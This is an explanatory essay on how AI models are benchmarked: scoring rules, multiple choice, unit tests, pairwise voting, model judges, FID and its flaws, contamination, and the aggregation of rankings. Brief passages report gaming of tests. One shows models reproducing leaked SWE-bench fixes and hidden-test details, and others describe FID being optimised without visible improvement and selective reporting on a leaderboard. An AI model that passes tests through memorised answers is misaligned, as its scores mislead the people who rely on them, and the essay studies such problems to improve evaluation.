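LLaVA-OneVision gained 18.6 points between the first column and the third, nearly as much as the improvement from AlexNet to ResNet-50. InternVL3.5 went from 21 points ahead of LLaVA-OneVision under exact match to 3 points behind it under free description. By contrast, the scoring rule had hardly affected the ranking of the photo classifiers of the 2010s.

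A reply outside the list of classes may still be sensible. GPT-4o answered "seagull" for a photograph labeled "breakwater", and the list has no class for seagulls. All four models gave replies outside the list most often for photographs that show nothing on it.

Matching by meaning is not fully reliable either. For Qwen3-VL, the encoder matched only 39% of the outside replies to a correct class. Kisel and colleagues report each model's results with whichever encoder worked best for it, which probably inflates the scores of the last two methods a little.

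These choices help explain why earlier studies disagreed. In 2024 Yuhui Zhang and colleagues found that multimodal models did far worse on ImageNet than CLIP, an older model that matches pictures with captions. The same year, Huan Liu and colleagues found that newer multimodal models came close to CLIP or passed it. Kisel and colleagues point out that Zhang's team looked for the class name in the model's reply, which misses synonyms, while Liu's team mostly used multiple-choice questions, which are much easier.

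### Multiple-choice questions

A multiple-choice test uses the same scoring rule as the challenge. The model gets a question and usually four options, one of which the designers recorded as correct. Its score is the share of questions on which it picks that option. With four options, random guessing scores 25% on average.

The score depends heavily on the wrong options. Kisel and colleagues tested GPT-4o on the same 625 photographs, one per class, with three sets of alternatives:

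| Wrong options offered with the recorded class | Accuracy on the original labels |
|---|---|
| Three classes picked at random | 99.6% |
| Three classes that a strong classifier tends to confuse with it | 90.7% |
| All 999 other classes | 74.7% |

A reader who saw only the first row would conclude that GPT-4o had solved ImageNet. Liu's team had reported that harder options lowered one model's score by just 2.3 points, but they ran the test once and chose the options by how similar the class names were, and classes that look alike can have quite different names.

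The test also contains errors that the 99.6% score doesn't reveal. On 55 of the 625 photographs, the new annotators found objects from the list but rejected the recorded class, and on another 33 they found nothing from the list. GPT-4o still picked the recorded class on all but two or three of the 625. A wrong label is usually close to the truth, so it is still the best choice if the other options are, say, a bulldozer, a flute and a lemon. A multiple-choice test can therefore reward agreement with a wrong label, and the error is easy to miss because the better answer isn't among the options.

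The multiple-choice format also narrows what the test measures. Picking a diagnosis from four options is easier than coming up with one, as doctors must.

### Answers that a program can check

For some tasks, software can check an answer that nobody wrote down in advance. The most common example is programming. The model receives a description of what a program should do and writes the program. The benchmark then runs it on unit tests, which compare its outputs for a set of inputs with the expected outputs. Two programs with no lines in common can both pass, whereas comparing them with a single stored program would reject at least one. The usual score is the share of problems on which the model's program passes every test.

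A program can pass its tests and still be wrong. Suppose the task is to return the largest number in a list, and the tests are the lists (3, 1, 2) and (5). A program that starts with a running maximum of 0 and replaces it whenever it meets a larger number passes both. On the list (−4, −2) it returns 0, which is not in the list. More tests would catch this error, but no finite set of tests can prove a program correct for every input. Ordinary tests also don't measure whether the code is readable or safe to use.

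Proof checkers remove that gap for mathematics. The model receives a theorem in a formal language and must write a proof in that language. The checker accepts the proof only if each step follows from the rules, so a proof that passes is correct, however strange it looks. The formal statement can still be wrong. If the person who translated the theorem left out a condition or made it too easy, the checker will accept a valid proof of something other than the intended theorem.

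In mathematics, it is easier to ask for a final number and compare it with the stored answer, as ImageNet did with labels. The comparison must treat 1/2 and 0.5 as equal. This method doesn't check the reasoning, so a model can reach the right answer by luck or through a faulty argument.

### Votes between two answers

When no program can check the answers, people can compare them. On Chatbot Arena, the best-known site for this, a visitor types a question, reads the replies of two unnamed models and votes for the better one. The site then has to turn many votes into a ranking.

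The standard method is a statistical model that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It gives every competitor a strength, here a for model A and b for model B, and assumes that

P(A beats B) = exp(a) / (exp(a) + exp(b))

Software then looks for the strengths that make the recorded votes most probable. Suppose A wins 60 of 100 votes against B, and B wins 75 of 100 against C. The first result gives a − b = ln(60/40) ≈ 0.41 and the second gives b − c = ln(75/25) ≈ 1.10. The gap between A and C is about 1.50, so A should beat C about 82% of the time, even though nobody has compared the two. Leaderboards usually multiply the strengths by about 174 so that they resemble chess ratings, which puts A 70 points above B.

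Ratings are relative, so they would stay the same if every model improved equally, and they give no checkable error rate. They also require many votes. If model A wins 60% of 100 votes, its true share is uncertain by about ten points either way, and it takes about 10,000 votes to distinguish a true share of 51% from an even split.

The formula also assumes that a single number is enough to describe each model. Recht and colleagues made the same assumption about image classifiers, and it held for photographs like those in the original test set but failed for drawings. If model A writes better letters and model C writes better code, their ratings depend on how many visitors ask for letters and how many ask for code.

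The most serious limit of voting is that it measures which answer people prefer rather than which is correct. A voter who asks a medical question usually can't tell which of two fluent replies is correct, and may well choose the longer or more confident one. This hardly matters for a poem, because a poem is mostly meant to be liked.

### Models as judges

Human grading is slow and expensive, so many benchmarks use another model to grade answers. This judge receives the question, one or two answers, and a list of criteria, and returns a score or picks the better of the two answers.

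ECHO, a benchmark for image generators, is a good example because its designers checked their judges against people. In *Constantly Improving Image Models Need Constantly Improving Benchmarks*, Ge, Luo and colleagues (2025) thought existing tests had fallen behind what people do with new models. They searched Twitter/X for posts about OpenAI's image generator in GPT-4o, and used language models to filter the posts and extract prompts. From an initial 68,000 posts and their replies they got over 31,000 prompts, or over 35,000 in the version published at the ICLR conference in 2026. The benchmark uses 848 text prompts and 710 prompts that come with an image. Typical requests are to translate the label on a product or to make a receipt with a given total.

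The scoring of the eight systems went as follows:

1. Three judges (GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 and Qwen2.5-VL) each gave every output a score, after writing out their reasoning about how well it followed the prompt and how good it looked.
2. For each pair of systems, a judge's vote went to the output it had scored higher, and the majority of the three judges decided the winner.
3. A system earned 1 for a win, 0.5 for a tie and 0 for a loss. Its win rate is the average over all its comparisons.

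GPT-4o's image generator ranked first on the prompts with images, and Google's Nano Banana ranked second. GPT-4o's relative lead over the best open model was 3.2 times as large as on an earlier editing benchmark.

Ge and colleagues then asked five experts to rank the eight outputs for 200 prompts. The rank correlation between the judge and the experts, measured by Kendall's tau, was 0.12 for GPT-4o, 0.08 for Gemini and 0.05 for Qwen, and Qwen's result could easily be chance. Ignoring ties, a tau of 0.12 means that the judge and the experts put about 56 pairs out of 100 in the same order, compared with 50 by chance. The experts did not agree closely with one another either, with an average rank correlation between two of them of about 0.36, calculated by hand from the published figure.

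Noise of this kind partly cancels out over 1,558 prompts, so the win rates may be more reliable than the agreement on single prompts suggests. Bias does not cancel out, and two of the three judges came from companies with systems in the contest. Those companies took the first two places, which could reflect bias or merit. The prompts probably also favoured OpenAI, since they came from posts about its generator and people are more likely to share successes than failures, as Ge and colleagues point out. They advise reading such a benchmark as a comparison with the best-known model of the moment.

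The team also used the posts to find a specific problem it could measure without a judge. Users had complained that GPT-4o's generator gave pictures a yellow tint, so the team measured the average colour difference between input and output images and found that it was largest for that generator.

Hardt, in the essay for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, doubts that models can evaluate each other at the frontier, where they can do more than the people who would have to check their verdicts. A judge may miss the flaw in a proof it could not have found itself, and even a judge as strong as the models it grades may share their mistakes, as the ImageNet classifiers did when they failed on the same photographs. Model judges are therefore most reliable when they grade weaker models, for which better evidence is usually available anyway.

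### The Fréchet Inception Distance

Image generation has had an automatic score since 2017, and it takes its idea of an image from the ImageNet challenge. Heusel, Ramsauer and colleagues (2017), in *GANs Trained by a Two Time-Scale Update Rule*, introduced the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) for judging GANs, a type of image generator. The score in use at the time looked only at the generated pictures. FID compares them with real ones, as a set:

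1. Take a large number of generated images, usually 50,000, and a reference set of real ones.
2. Run every image through Inception-v3, a network that learned to recognise the challenge's 1,000 classes, and keep the 2,048 numbers (features) that it computes just before the class scores.
3. For each set, calculate the mean μ of the features and their covariance matrix Σ, which records how much each feature varies and how the features vary together.
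4. Treat both sets as normal distributions and calculate the Fréchet distance between them.

With r for real and g for generated, the formula is

FID = ‖μᵣ − μ_g‖² + Tr(Σᵣ + Σ_g − 2(ΣᵣΣ_g)^½)

where Tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. A lower value is better. If there were only one feature, the formula would reduce to the squared difference of the means plus the squared difference of the standard deviations. Suppose that feature measures how furry a picture is:

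| Images | Mean | Standard deviation | Distance from the real images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real | 10 | 3 | 0 |
| Generator A | 12 | 3 | (10 − 12)² + (3 − 3)² = 4 |
| Generator B | 10 | 1 | (10 − 10)² + (3 − 1)² = 4 |

A generator that makes everything too furry can have the same distance from the real images as one that gets the average right but makes nearly the same picture every time. The distance alone doesn't show which fault a generator has.

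A distance of 0 doesn't mean that the sets are alike, either. Suppose half of the real images have the value 7 and half have 13, so the mean is 10 and the standard deviation is 3. A generator whose values form a bell curve with the same mean and standard deviation gets a perfect score, although most of its images fall between 7 and 13, where there are no real ones. *The Fault in Our Metrics* (Vashist, Santhosh and colleagues, 2026) gives a two-dimensional example, in which points arranged in two different pentagons have a Fréchet distance of zero.

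The alternatives that score realism and variety separately also failed on the pentagons. They draw a ball around each real image in feature space and count a generated image as realistic if it falls inside any ball. These balls can be very large. When Vashist and colleagues added visible distortion to 5,000 photographs, one such measure of realism stayed at 1.00 at every level of distortion. They propose using the distance from each image to its nearest neighbour in the other set, which rose by 11% over the same range.

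FID also depends on the number of images. Vashist and colleagues compared random samples of real ImageNet training photographs with the whole training set. The FID was 4.13 for 10,000 photographs, 1.37 for 30,000 and 0.85 for 50,000. Scores are therefore comparable only if they use the same number of images.

### What the distance inherits from ImageNet

FID's features come from a network trained only to tell the 1,000 ImageNet classes apart, so the score can ignore whatever doesn't help with that. Kynkäänniemi, Karras and colleagues (2022), in *The Role of ImageNet Classes in Fréchet Inception Distance*, mapped which parts of a generated picture affect the score most. None of the classes is for faces, and on a dataset of portraits the score depended mainly on areas outside the face, where the network found a seat belt, a bow tie or a mortarboard.

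They then lowered the FID without changing the generator. They made 250,000 pictures with one generator, gave each picture a weight, adjusted the weights to minimise FID, and drew 50,000 pictures according to the weights. As a check, they calculated the same distance with features from CLIP, which did not learn from ImageNet's labels:

| Dataset | FID before | FID after | Change in FID | Change with CLIP features |
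|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faces | 5.30 | 1.78 | −66% | −4% |
| Cats | 8.25 | 3.05 | −63% | −11% |
| Cars | 5.65 | 2.11 | −63% | −5% |
| Places | 12.96 | 3.59 | −72% | −11% |
| Dogs | 10.25 | 5.92 | −42% | −5% |

Kynkäänniemi and colleagues write that people would regard a 60% improvement as a major breakthrough and should see it at a glance, but they could not see a clear difference. The high-weight and low-weight pictures contained about equal shares of realistic and flawed ones.

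This can also happen by accident. Projected FastGAN is a generator trained with the help of a network pre-trained on ImageNet. On portraits it had about the same FID as StyleGAN2, an established generator, but its faces had more distortions, and an earlier study had found that people liked them less. It had probably learned from the pre-trained network to reproduce the details that improve FID.

Kynkäänniemi and colleagues still think FID is useful for following one training run or comparing settings of one design. They doubt its use for comparing designs that differ a lot, and public rankings consist mostly of such comparisons.

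### How badly it ranks models

The largest comparison with human judgement, *Exposing flaws of generative model evaluation metrics* (Stein, Cresswell and colleagues, 2023), covers 41 generators on four datasets. The team paid over 1,000 people to judge whether single images were real or generated, and collected 207,000 answers. A generator's score was the share of images that people misjudged. Diffusion models, which start from random noise and remove it step by step, fooled people most often on three of the four datasets, including ImageNet, but GANs often had the better FID. The discrepancy came from the features rather than from differences in variety, and it went away when the team replaced Inception-v3 with DINOv2, a network that learned from unlabelled images.

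An earlier paper, *Visual Intelligence through Human Interaction* (2021), reports a rank correlation of −0.03 between FID and human judgements of realism, where −1 would be ideal. This looks even worse for FID, but it is weaker evidence because the comparison covered only about six sets of generated images, judging by the published significance levels.

By 2026 FID had also saturated on ImageNet. The real validation images have an FID of 1.68 when compared with the training images, which serve as the reference set, and several generators have better (lower) scores. Yang, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *Representation Fréchet Loss for Visual Generation*, reached 0.72 by training generators to minimize the Fréchet distance directly. This had seemed impractical because estimating FID takes tens of thousands of images, which would be needed at every training step. They kept running averages of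 the feature statistics and used only the newest 1,024 images to adjust the weights.

They also trained one generator on the features of different networks. The last column below uses CLIP, which none of these versions trained on. It gives the distance from the training images as a multiple of the distance for real validation images:

| Images | FID | Distance with CLIP features |
|---|---|---|
| Real validation images | 1.68 | 1.0 |
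| Generator before the extra training | 3.31 | 23.3 |
| Trained on Inception-v3 features | 0.81 | 21.1 |
| Trained on DINOv2 features | 4.89 | 15.8 |
| Trained on SigLIP 2 features | 7.71 | 10.8 |
| Trained on SigLIP 2, Inception-v3 and MAE features | 0.94 | 9.8 |

As measured by CLIP, the version with the worst FID was about twice as close to real photographs as the version with the best FID. Yang and colleagues also found that the objects in the worst-FID version's images were better formed. When they asked people to choose between two images, people chose real photographs more often than images from even the best generator in the study.

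The generator's FID of 0.72 is lower than the 0.85 that Vashist and colleagues measured for 50,000 of the training photographs, although no generator can be more like those photographs than they are themselves. The two teams may have processed images slightly differently, but at this level a lower FID no longer means more realistic images. The validation images score 1.68, probably because the organisers collected them later than the training images.

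Direct training is an extreme case, but ordinary tuning has a similar effect. *Rethinking FID Through the Geometry of the Reference Dataset* (2026) cites a 2025 study in which the setting with the lowest FID produced the worst individual pictures, as scored by a model of human preferences. It also cites a 2024 study in which stronger distortion improved the FID.

### GPIC

Fei-Fei Li, who organised the first ImageNet challenge, is also an author of a proposed replacement for ImageNet in image generation. Chandrasegaran, Sargent and colleagues (2026) argue in *GPIC* that generating pictures from 1,000 class names no longer matches current practice, in which people describe a picture in sentences, and that after a decade of competition FID is no longer a useful measure.

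GPIC, the Giant Permissive Image Corpus, has 100 million training images, 200,000 validation images and a million test images. About 88% come from Flickr and the rest from Wikimedia, all under licences that allow commercial use. A vision-language model wrote the captions. Like ImageNet's challenge data, GPIC is a fixed set of files, whereas many large collections are lists of web addresses that lose images as links stop working.

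To score a generator, a researcher uses it to make one image for each of 50,000 fixed captions from the test set, then calculates the Fréchet distance between those images and all one million test images. This metric, FD-DINOv2, uses the same formula as FID but takes its features from DINOv2. On ImageNet, every generator that Chandrasegaran and colleagues checked still scored worse than real images on this metric.

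They also published scores for real photographs, which FID users have often lacked. Fifty thousand real test images score 7.44 against the full test set only because the sample is small, and the benchmark could no longer measure progress once models reached that score. The team's baseline generator, which has 1.1 billion weights and trained for about 40 hours on eight graphics processors, scored 76.25, about ten times as much. The same generator scored 204 when it was set to follow the caption less closely, so two papers can compare their models fairly only if both tuned this setting.

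The new metric corrects FID's features but keeps its other weaknesses. It still uses only means and covariances, and it compares whole sets of images, so shuffling the generated images among the captions would not change the score. For the same reason, a program that ignored the captions and returned 50,000 random training photographs should score about as well as real test images do. Chandrasegaran and colleagues chose held-out test images as the reference because a comparison with training images can fail to reveal memorisation. That choice helps if a generator imitates quirks of the training set, but it would not expose this program. The team also reports precision and recall, which compare sets in the same way. Judges like those ECHO uses at least look at each picture next to its prompt.

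A generator could also train on DINOv2 features, as one version in Yang and colleagues' table did. GPIC's rules strongly discourage this and require researchers to disclose it. Researchers score their own models with public software, so the rule depends on their honesty, like the challenge's rule on outside training data.

It is too early to know whether GPIC will replace ImageNet. At least one other group has adopted it. *Scaling Muon for Diffusion Transformers* (2026) describes training on all 100 million of its images and evaluating on its test set.

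### Where exact scoring survives

Scoring without judgement is still possible wherever the task itself fixes what counts as right:

- **A closed list of answers.** Classification and multiple-choice questions belong here, provided that the labels are good and the wrong options are hard.
- **A single value.** A calculation, a date or the name of a chemical compound has one correct answer, even if people can write it in several ways.
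- **A formal specification.** Proof checkers settle whether a proof is valid, and unit tests come close for programs.
- **A game or puzzle with rules.** A chess program wins or loses, and software can check a completed sudoku without knowing the solution in advance.

Essays, advice, conversation and most pictures fall outside the list, so a benchmark has to score them with people, models that stand in for people, or a distance between sets. Many requests are mixed. For one of ECHO's receipts, software could in principle check the total against the prompt, but a judge has to decide whether the result looks like a real receipt.

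## Generative models: unknown training data, many tasks and changing test conditions

In the ImageNet challenge's main track, every team trained on the same photographs for the same task and was tested on the same images, so a clearly lower error usually meant a better method. Developers of language models, however, choose their own training data, and their models can attempt almost any task. A model's score also depends on the prompt, tools and computing time used in the test. A difference in any of these can put one model ahead of another, and a leaderboard rarely shows which one did.

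### What the model has already seen

Models trained on web text have no equivalent of the challenge's provided-data track. Developers collect their own text, and few publish it. *Language model developers should report train-test overlap* (2024) examined 30 language models and found that developers had published enough information about only 9 for outsiders to judge how much of a test was in the training data.

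A model's training data may contain test questions or answers, a problem called contamination. This is more direct than test-set reuse, in which researchers learn a little from each score, because a contaminated model may have learned the answers themselves. Contamination is also hard to avoid, because people copy a new benchmark into code repositories, forums and other datasets soon after its release, as *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* (2026) points out.

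*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (November 2026) measured contamination in four public base models, which are trained to predict text but not yet to follow instructions. The researchers gave each model a few solved examples from a benchmark and then a new question, and let it keep writing after it answered. They counted a test question as leaked only if the model wrote out the whole question, any options and the recorded answer, none of which were in the prompt.

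Baidu's model, ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base, answered one problem from HumanEval, a set of programming tasks, and then wrote out the next four in order with their solutions. It even reproduced the misspelling "examble" from the original. Here are the leaked shares on three of the 20 benchmarks, and the average score over all 20 before and after the researchers counted every leaked question as wrong, in per cent:

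| Base model | HumanEval leaked | OpenBookQA leaked | GSM8K leaked | Average score | Average with leaked questions counted as wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERNIE-5.5-Flash | 96.3 | 85.4 | 80.1 | 85.2 | 68.6 |
| MiMo-V2.5 | 73.8 | 0.0 | 4.4 | 80.0 | 75.0 |
| Hy3-preview | 6.7 | 0.0 | 5.1 | 79.9 | 78.6 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 9.1 | 0.0 | 0.8 | 78.0 | 76.5 |

ERNIE falls from first place to last. This is very strong evidence that its training data contained the tests, though it does not show whether Baidu included them on purpose or collected them along with other web pages.

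However, the adjusted score is a poor estimate of the model's real ability. ERNIE's HumanEval score drops from 100% to 3.66%, but only 3.7% of the problems had not leaked, so the model solved all of the unleaked problems. By the same arithmetic, it correctly answered about 97% of the unleaked OpenBookQA questions and about 86% of the unleaked GSM8K questions, compared with 99% and 91% on the full tests. It may have been able to answer most of the leaked questions without having trained on them, or it may have trained on the remaining questions too and failed to reproduce them word for word. The data are not enough to tell which explanation is right.

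### How much a leak is worth

*LeakScale* (Singh, 2026) measured the effect of exposure in a controlled experiment. Singh wrote 2,048 small SQL and Python tasks, each showing a meaningless key and four plausible values. Only a private table recorded which value belonged to the key, so a model without the table could do no better than chance (25%).

Singh then trained two versions of each of two open models, Mistral 7B and Gemma 4 31B. One version received the table's entries for half of the tasks, the other received the entries for the other half, and both received the same amount of unrelated training. Every task therefore had one version that had learned the answer and one that had not, so differences in difficulty between tasks could not affect the comparison.

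Exposure raised accuracy by 3.2 to 10.7 percentage points, depending on the model and the language. The gain was still 3.2 to 10.3 points when Singh reworded the tasks, which shows that rewording a leaked question is a weak defence. When Singh changed the names and structure of the data, the gain was 2.8 to 5.6 points. These figures can't be used to correct scores on a real benchmark, because the tasks were impossible without the leaked fact and the size of the gain depends on how strongly Singh applied the extra training.

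For *K2-Horizon* (2026), a set of open models, the developers searched the training data for runs of eight tokens (words or pieces of words) that also occur in a benchmark, and removed documents that overlapped too much. Matches were rare, at most 0.026% of the documents in any part of the data. The developers note that the scan cannot find paraphrased or translated questions, and Singh's results suggest that such text could still raise a score.

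Contamination can also reach a model through a benchmark's sources. SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 real bug reports from public Python projects, and a model has to write a fix that passes tests it has not seen. The projects' own fixes are public too. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) describes an attempt to get GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash to reproduce the solutions. For some tasks, each model reproduced the original fix or exact details of the problem statement. GPT-5.2 also solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had considered almost impossible. In one of them, the hidden tests required a parameter called "edit_only" that the task description did not ask for, and the model's reasoning referred to the release that added it.

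Developers can prepare a model for a test by training it on many similar tasks, as well as on the test itself. MaxxBench, a 2026 benchmark, takes 89 tasks from the coding benchmark DeepSWE and slightly changes their requirements or starting code, for example by requiring lowercase filenames. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* repeated the comparison between the original and altered tasks. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash fell from 75.8% on the original tasks to 62.5% on the altered ones, and Kimi K3.1 Pro fell from 83.8% to 68.0%. Some of the drop may have occurred because the alterations made the tasks harder.

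### Hiding the questions, or writing them later

FrontierMath and Humanity's Last Exam, two collections of very hard questions, still use the challenge's own remedy, a secret test set. The ImageNet organisers sent out photographs, received answers and kept the labels, but anyone who tests a commercial language model has to send the questions to the company that made it. Sculley, Cukierski and colleagues (2025), in *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation*, therefore propose treating a test as leaked once anyone has put it online or sent it to a model over a network. Many developers offer settings that stop them from storing what users send, but a benchmark's owner has to trust that the settings work and that nobody forgets to switch them on.

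Keeping the questions private also prevents other researchers from checking the test. One compromise is to publish half of them, as the FACTS Grounding leaderboard does. A model that does much better on the public half than on the private half has probably trained on the public questions.

Another approach is to use questions that did not exist when the model was trained. LiveBench bases questions on recent news articles and research papers, and LiveCodeBench uses new programming problems. *Uncheatable Eval* (2026) measures how well a base model compresses newly published text, which depends on how well the model predicts each next word. This method needs no questions or answer keys, but predicting text well differs from what most users want a model to do.

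Each refresh of a test costs money, and many subjects have no steady supply of new material. Refreshing also gives up the fixed data that made the challenge's error rates comparable from year to year. When the questions change every month, scores may rise only because the new questions are easier.

### Giving every model the same preparation

In the essay for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, Hardt accepts that models differ in how well their training has prepared them for a test, and proposes giving them all the same extra training on the task beforehand. Hardt compares the problem to an exam that a weaker student passes by cramming. If every model gets the same extra training, the advantage from earlier cramming should shrink.

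Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026) tried this in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, using 61 open models with up to 14 billion weights and 24 benchmarks that come with training examples. They fine-tuned every model on every benchmark's training examples, for five passes at each of three learning rates, and kept the version that did best on separate validation questions. That gave them 1,464 fine-tuned models to test.

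They then measured how well each pair of benchmarks agreed on the order of the models, using the rank correlation Kendall's tau. The average was 0.52 for the models as released and 0.76 after fine-tuning. This means that, on average, two benchmarks put about 76 of every 100 pairs of models in the same order before fine-tuning and about 88 after it. Agreement rose for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks.

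Agreement alone does not prove that the new rankings are more accurate, since the fine-tuning might have imposed its own order. Before any fine-tuning, Zhang and colleagues measured how well the base models predicted text published in 2025, after all of these models had been released. This ranking agreed well with the later benchmark rankings (0.78), so the order seems to have existed before the fine-tuning. The result also supports the idea behind *Uncheatable Eval*, at least for base models. For models that developers had trained to follow instructions, the agreement was only 0.51.

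It is less clear what the common order represents. After fine-tuning, a single factor explained 86% of the variation in the scores, and models pre-trained with more computing tended to score higher on it. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, warns that the main factor extracted statistically from benchmark scores often stands in for model size. The 61 models range from 70 million to 14 billion weights, so the common order probably reflects size in part. A ranking by size is less informative than an ImageNet result, which could show that residual connections were a good idea.

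The method has practical limits too. Many benchmarks no longer come with training data, and some companies do not easily allow outsiders to fine-tune their models. Zhang and colleagues blame the companies for this restriction, but it still excludes many of the models that people most want to compare. The result also depends on the training examples. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) reports that fine-tuning the same base model on different sets of reasoning problems can produce substantially different scores, and it proposes a version of the method that needs no training set. Finally, a score after fine-tuning measures what a model could become, so someone who will use the model as it is needs the ordinary score.

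### Many tasks and one ranking

The challenge could rank classifiers by one average because they all did the same task. A language model may be good at arithmetic and poor at translation, so designers test it on dozens of tasks and combine the results. HELM, a large set of language tests, combines them by counting how often each model beats the others across tasks. Without ties, this gives the same order as adding up each model's ranks on the individual tasks.

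Suppose model A beats model B on two tasks out of three. Their ranks are 1, 1 and 2 for A, and 2, 2 and 1 for B. The sums are 4 and 5, and the lower sum wins, so A is ahead. Now two weak models, C and D, join the ranking. They come last on the first two tasks but happen to fall between B and A on the third:

| Model | Rank on task 1 | Rank on task 2 | Rank on task 3 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | 2 | 2 | 1 | 5 |
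| A | 1 | 1 | 4 | 6 |
| C | 3 | 3 | 2 | 8 |
| D | 4 | 4 | 3 | 11 |

B now leads A, 5 against 6, although neither model has changed and A still beats B on the same two tasks. The new models placed between B and A on the one task A lost, so A is now three places behind B there instead of one.

A cleverer formula can't fully solve this. Zhang and Hardt (2024), in *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks*, treat tasks as voters and models as candidates, and apply a theorem about elections that the economist Kenneth Arrow proved around 1950. With at least three tasks and three models, no rule that uses only the rankings on each task can meet all of these conditions:

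- No single task decides the final ranking by itself.
- A model that is better than another on every task also ranks higher overall.
- The order of two models depends only on how those two compare on each task, and not on which other models are present.
- The rule works for any combination of rankings.

The sum of ranks breaks the third condition. ImageNet classification escapes the theorem because it has one task, which decides everything.

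Zhang and Hardt measured how much adding weaker models can reorder the top of a ranking. They took eleven benchmarks that rank by wins, started with the top fifth of the models on each, and searched for the weaker models that would change the order most. On more than half of the benchmarks, at least one top model could move by half the length of the top-fifth list or more. That can mean only two places, because seven of the eleven benchmarks cover only 26 image generators, which puts five models in the top fifth. The result is also a worst case, since nobody normally picks competitors to disrupt a ranking, although companies do decide which models to enter.

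Averaging the scores avoids this problem, but it gives the most influence to the task with the widest spread of scores. That spread depends on things like label quality and difficulty, which have little to do with how important the task is. Suppose A leads B by 2 points on each of two tasks and trails by 10 on a third, so B has the better average. If the designers replace four-fifths of the third task's labels with random ones, the gap on that task shrinks to about 2 points and A has the better average, even though each task still favours the same model as before.

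Zhang and Hardt searched for the most damaging noise of this kind in seven benchmarks that average scores. The Open LLM Leaderboard, which combined six different tasks, was among the least stable, and more than half of all pairs of models could change places. For comparison, they split ImageNet's 1,000 classes into 20 random groups of 50, treated each group as a task, and ranked 112 classifiers. The ranking was nearly as stable as one from a benchmark that repeats a single task 100 times, because a classifier that does well on one group of classes usually does well on the others.

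Across the benchmarks that average scores, instability was strongly correlated with disagreement between tasks (0.96). A combined ranking is therefore most reliable when the tasks agree, but that is also when it adds least to the ranking from any single task. Fine-tuning first should help because it makes benchmarks agree more. Otherwise, it is safer to publish the scores for each task and let readers decide which ones matter.

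### Prompts, tools and computing budgets

Each team in the ImageNet Challenge entered a complete program and had chosen every part of it. A language model's score depends on the model, the instructions it received, the software around it and the amount of computation it was allowed, but leaderboards usually name only the model.

Each of these can move a score by more than the gap between neighbouring models:

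- **Prompt.** In the tests of multimodal models on ImageNet photographs, leaving the list of class names out of the prompt raised LLaVA-OneVision's accuracy by about 9 points and lowered GPT-4o's by more than 5.
- **Tools.** In *SWE-agent* (2024), John Yang and colleagues had GPT-4 Turbo attempt 300 of the SWE-bench tasks. It solved 11% with an ordinary command line and 18% with special commands for searching, viewing and editing files.
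- **Computing budget.** In December 2024 the ARC Prize foundation tested OpenAI's o3 on ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles. The model scored 75.7% within the foundation's cost limit and 87.5% with about 172 times as much computing.

The ImageNet Challenge did not limit computing either, but its teams gained only a fraction of a point by averaging several networks, so the extra computing hardly affected the ranking of methods. A 12-point gain from more computing can decide which model ranks first.

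Independent testers try to hold these conditions constant by running all models with the same software, called a scaffold. But the scaffold has to improve as models do. The research group Epoch AI notes on its page for *SWE-bench Verified* that it significantly upgraded its scaffold in February 2026, so models tested before and after that date were not tested under quite the same conditions.

A more modest fix is to document the test conditions. *Eval Factsheets* proposes a 27-question form covering who made a test, what it measures, how it works and how reliable it is. Readers could use it to tell when two scores are not comparable, but it would not make the scores comparable.

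By limiting submissions, the challenge also tried to control which results developers published. In *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), Shivalika Singh and colleagues found that the voting site Chatbot Arena let some companies test many versions privately and publish only the best result. Meta tested 27 versions before it released Llama 4. Kearns cites the study as evidence that selective reporting has distorted comparisons on the site.

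Suppose a developer tests 27 equally good versions of a model and each rating has a standard error of 10 points. On average, the highest rating will be about 20 points too high, which corresponds to winning about 53% of votes against an equal model. If every developer tested 27 versions, all the ratings would be too high by similar amounts and the ranking would change little. The ranking is distorted because large companies can afford to test many more versions than academic groups can. The site allowed this, so unlike Baidu's team in 2015, the companies did not need extra accounts.

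### How long a benchmark lasts

According to Hardt, ImageNet helped researchers build better models for nearly a decade. The top score on its validation images was still rising in 2022. Recent benchmarks for language models have lost their usefulness much faster. GLUE, a set of language tests, came out in 2018, and its creators published a harder replacement, SuperGLUE, in 2019. OpenAI released SWE-bench Verified in August 2024 to correct faults in SWE-bench, a 2023 benchmark, and stopped reporting scores on the corrected version in February 2026.

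A benchmark that is useful only for a short time has not necessarily failed. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (2026) defines saturation as the point where a benchmark can no longer reliably distinguish between the best models, and adds that a valid benchmark may reach it because models have solved the task. This is roughly what happened with MNIST's handwritten digits.

SWE-bench Verified seems to have become obsolete for worse reasons. OpenAI had experienced engineers review 138 of its 500 tasks, which the model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. The engineers found serious faults in 59.4% of them. Some tests required a function name that the task never mentioned, and others checked for features that the task never requested. These faults affected about 82 tasks, or 16% of the benchmark, so a model that worked only from the task descriptions could hardly score much above 84%. The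 best published score had reached 80.9%. The leading models were therefore close to the limit set by the benchmark's errors, a stage that ImageNet, with its wrong labels, took about ten years to reach. Further gains would increasingly have come from models that had seen the answers.

OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement until better tests exist. Its contamination check found fewer and milder cases there, and no model reproduced a complete fix. But the tasks that OpenAI reports on are public, so they are presumably entering training data too.

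Contamination limits how long a public test for language models stays useful after its release, however good its questions are. ImageNet's validation labels were also public for the whole decade, but they did much less harm because most teams trained on a known set of photographs, and training on the validation images would have been obvious cheating. Older tests remain in use for comparisons that need fewer resources. Several of the 20 benchmarks in the contamination study date from before 2021, and researchers still report results on them for base models.

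### The case for bringing back competitions

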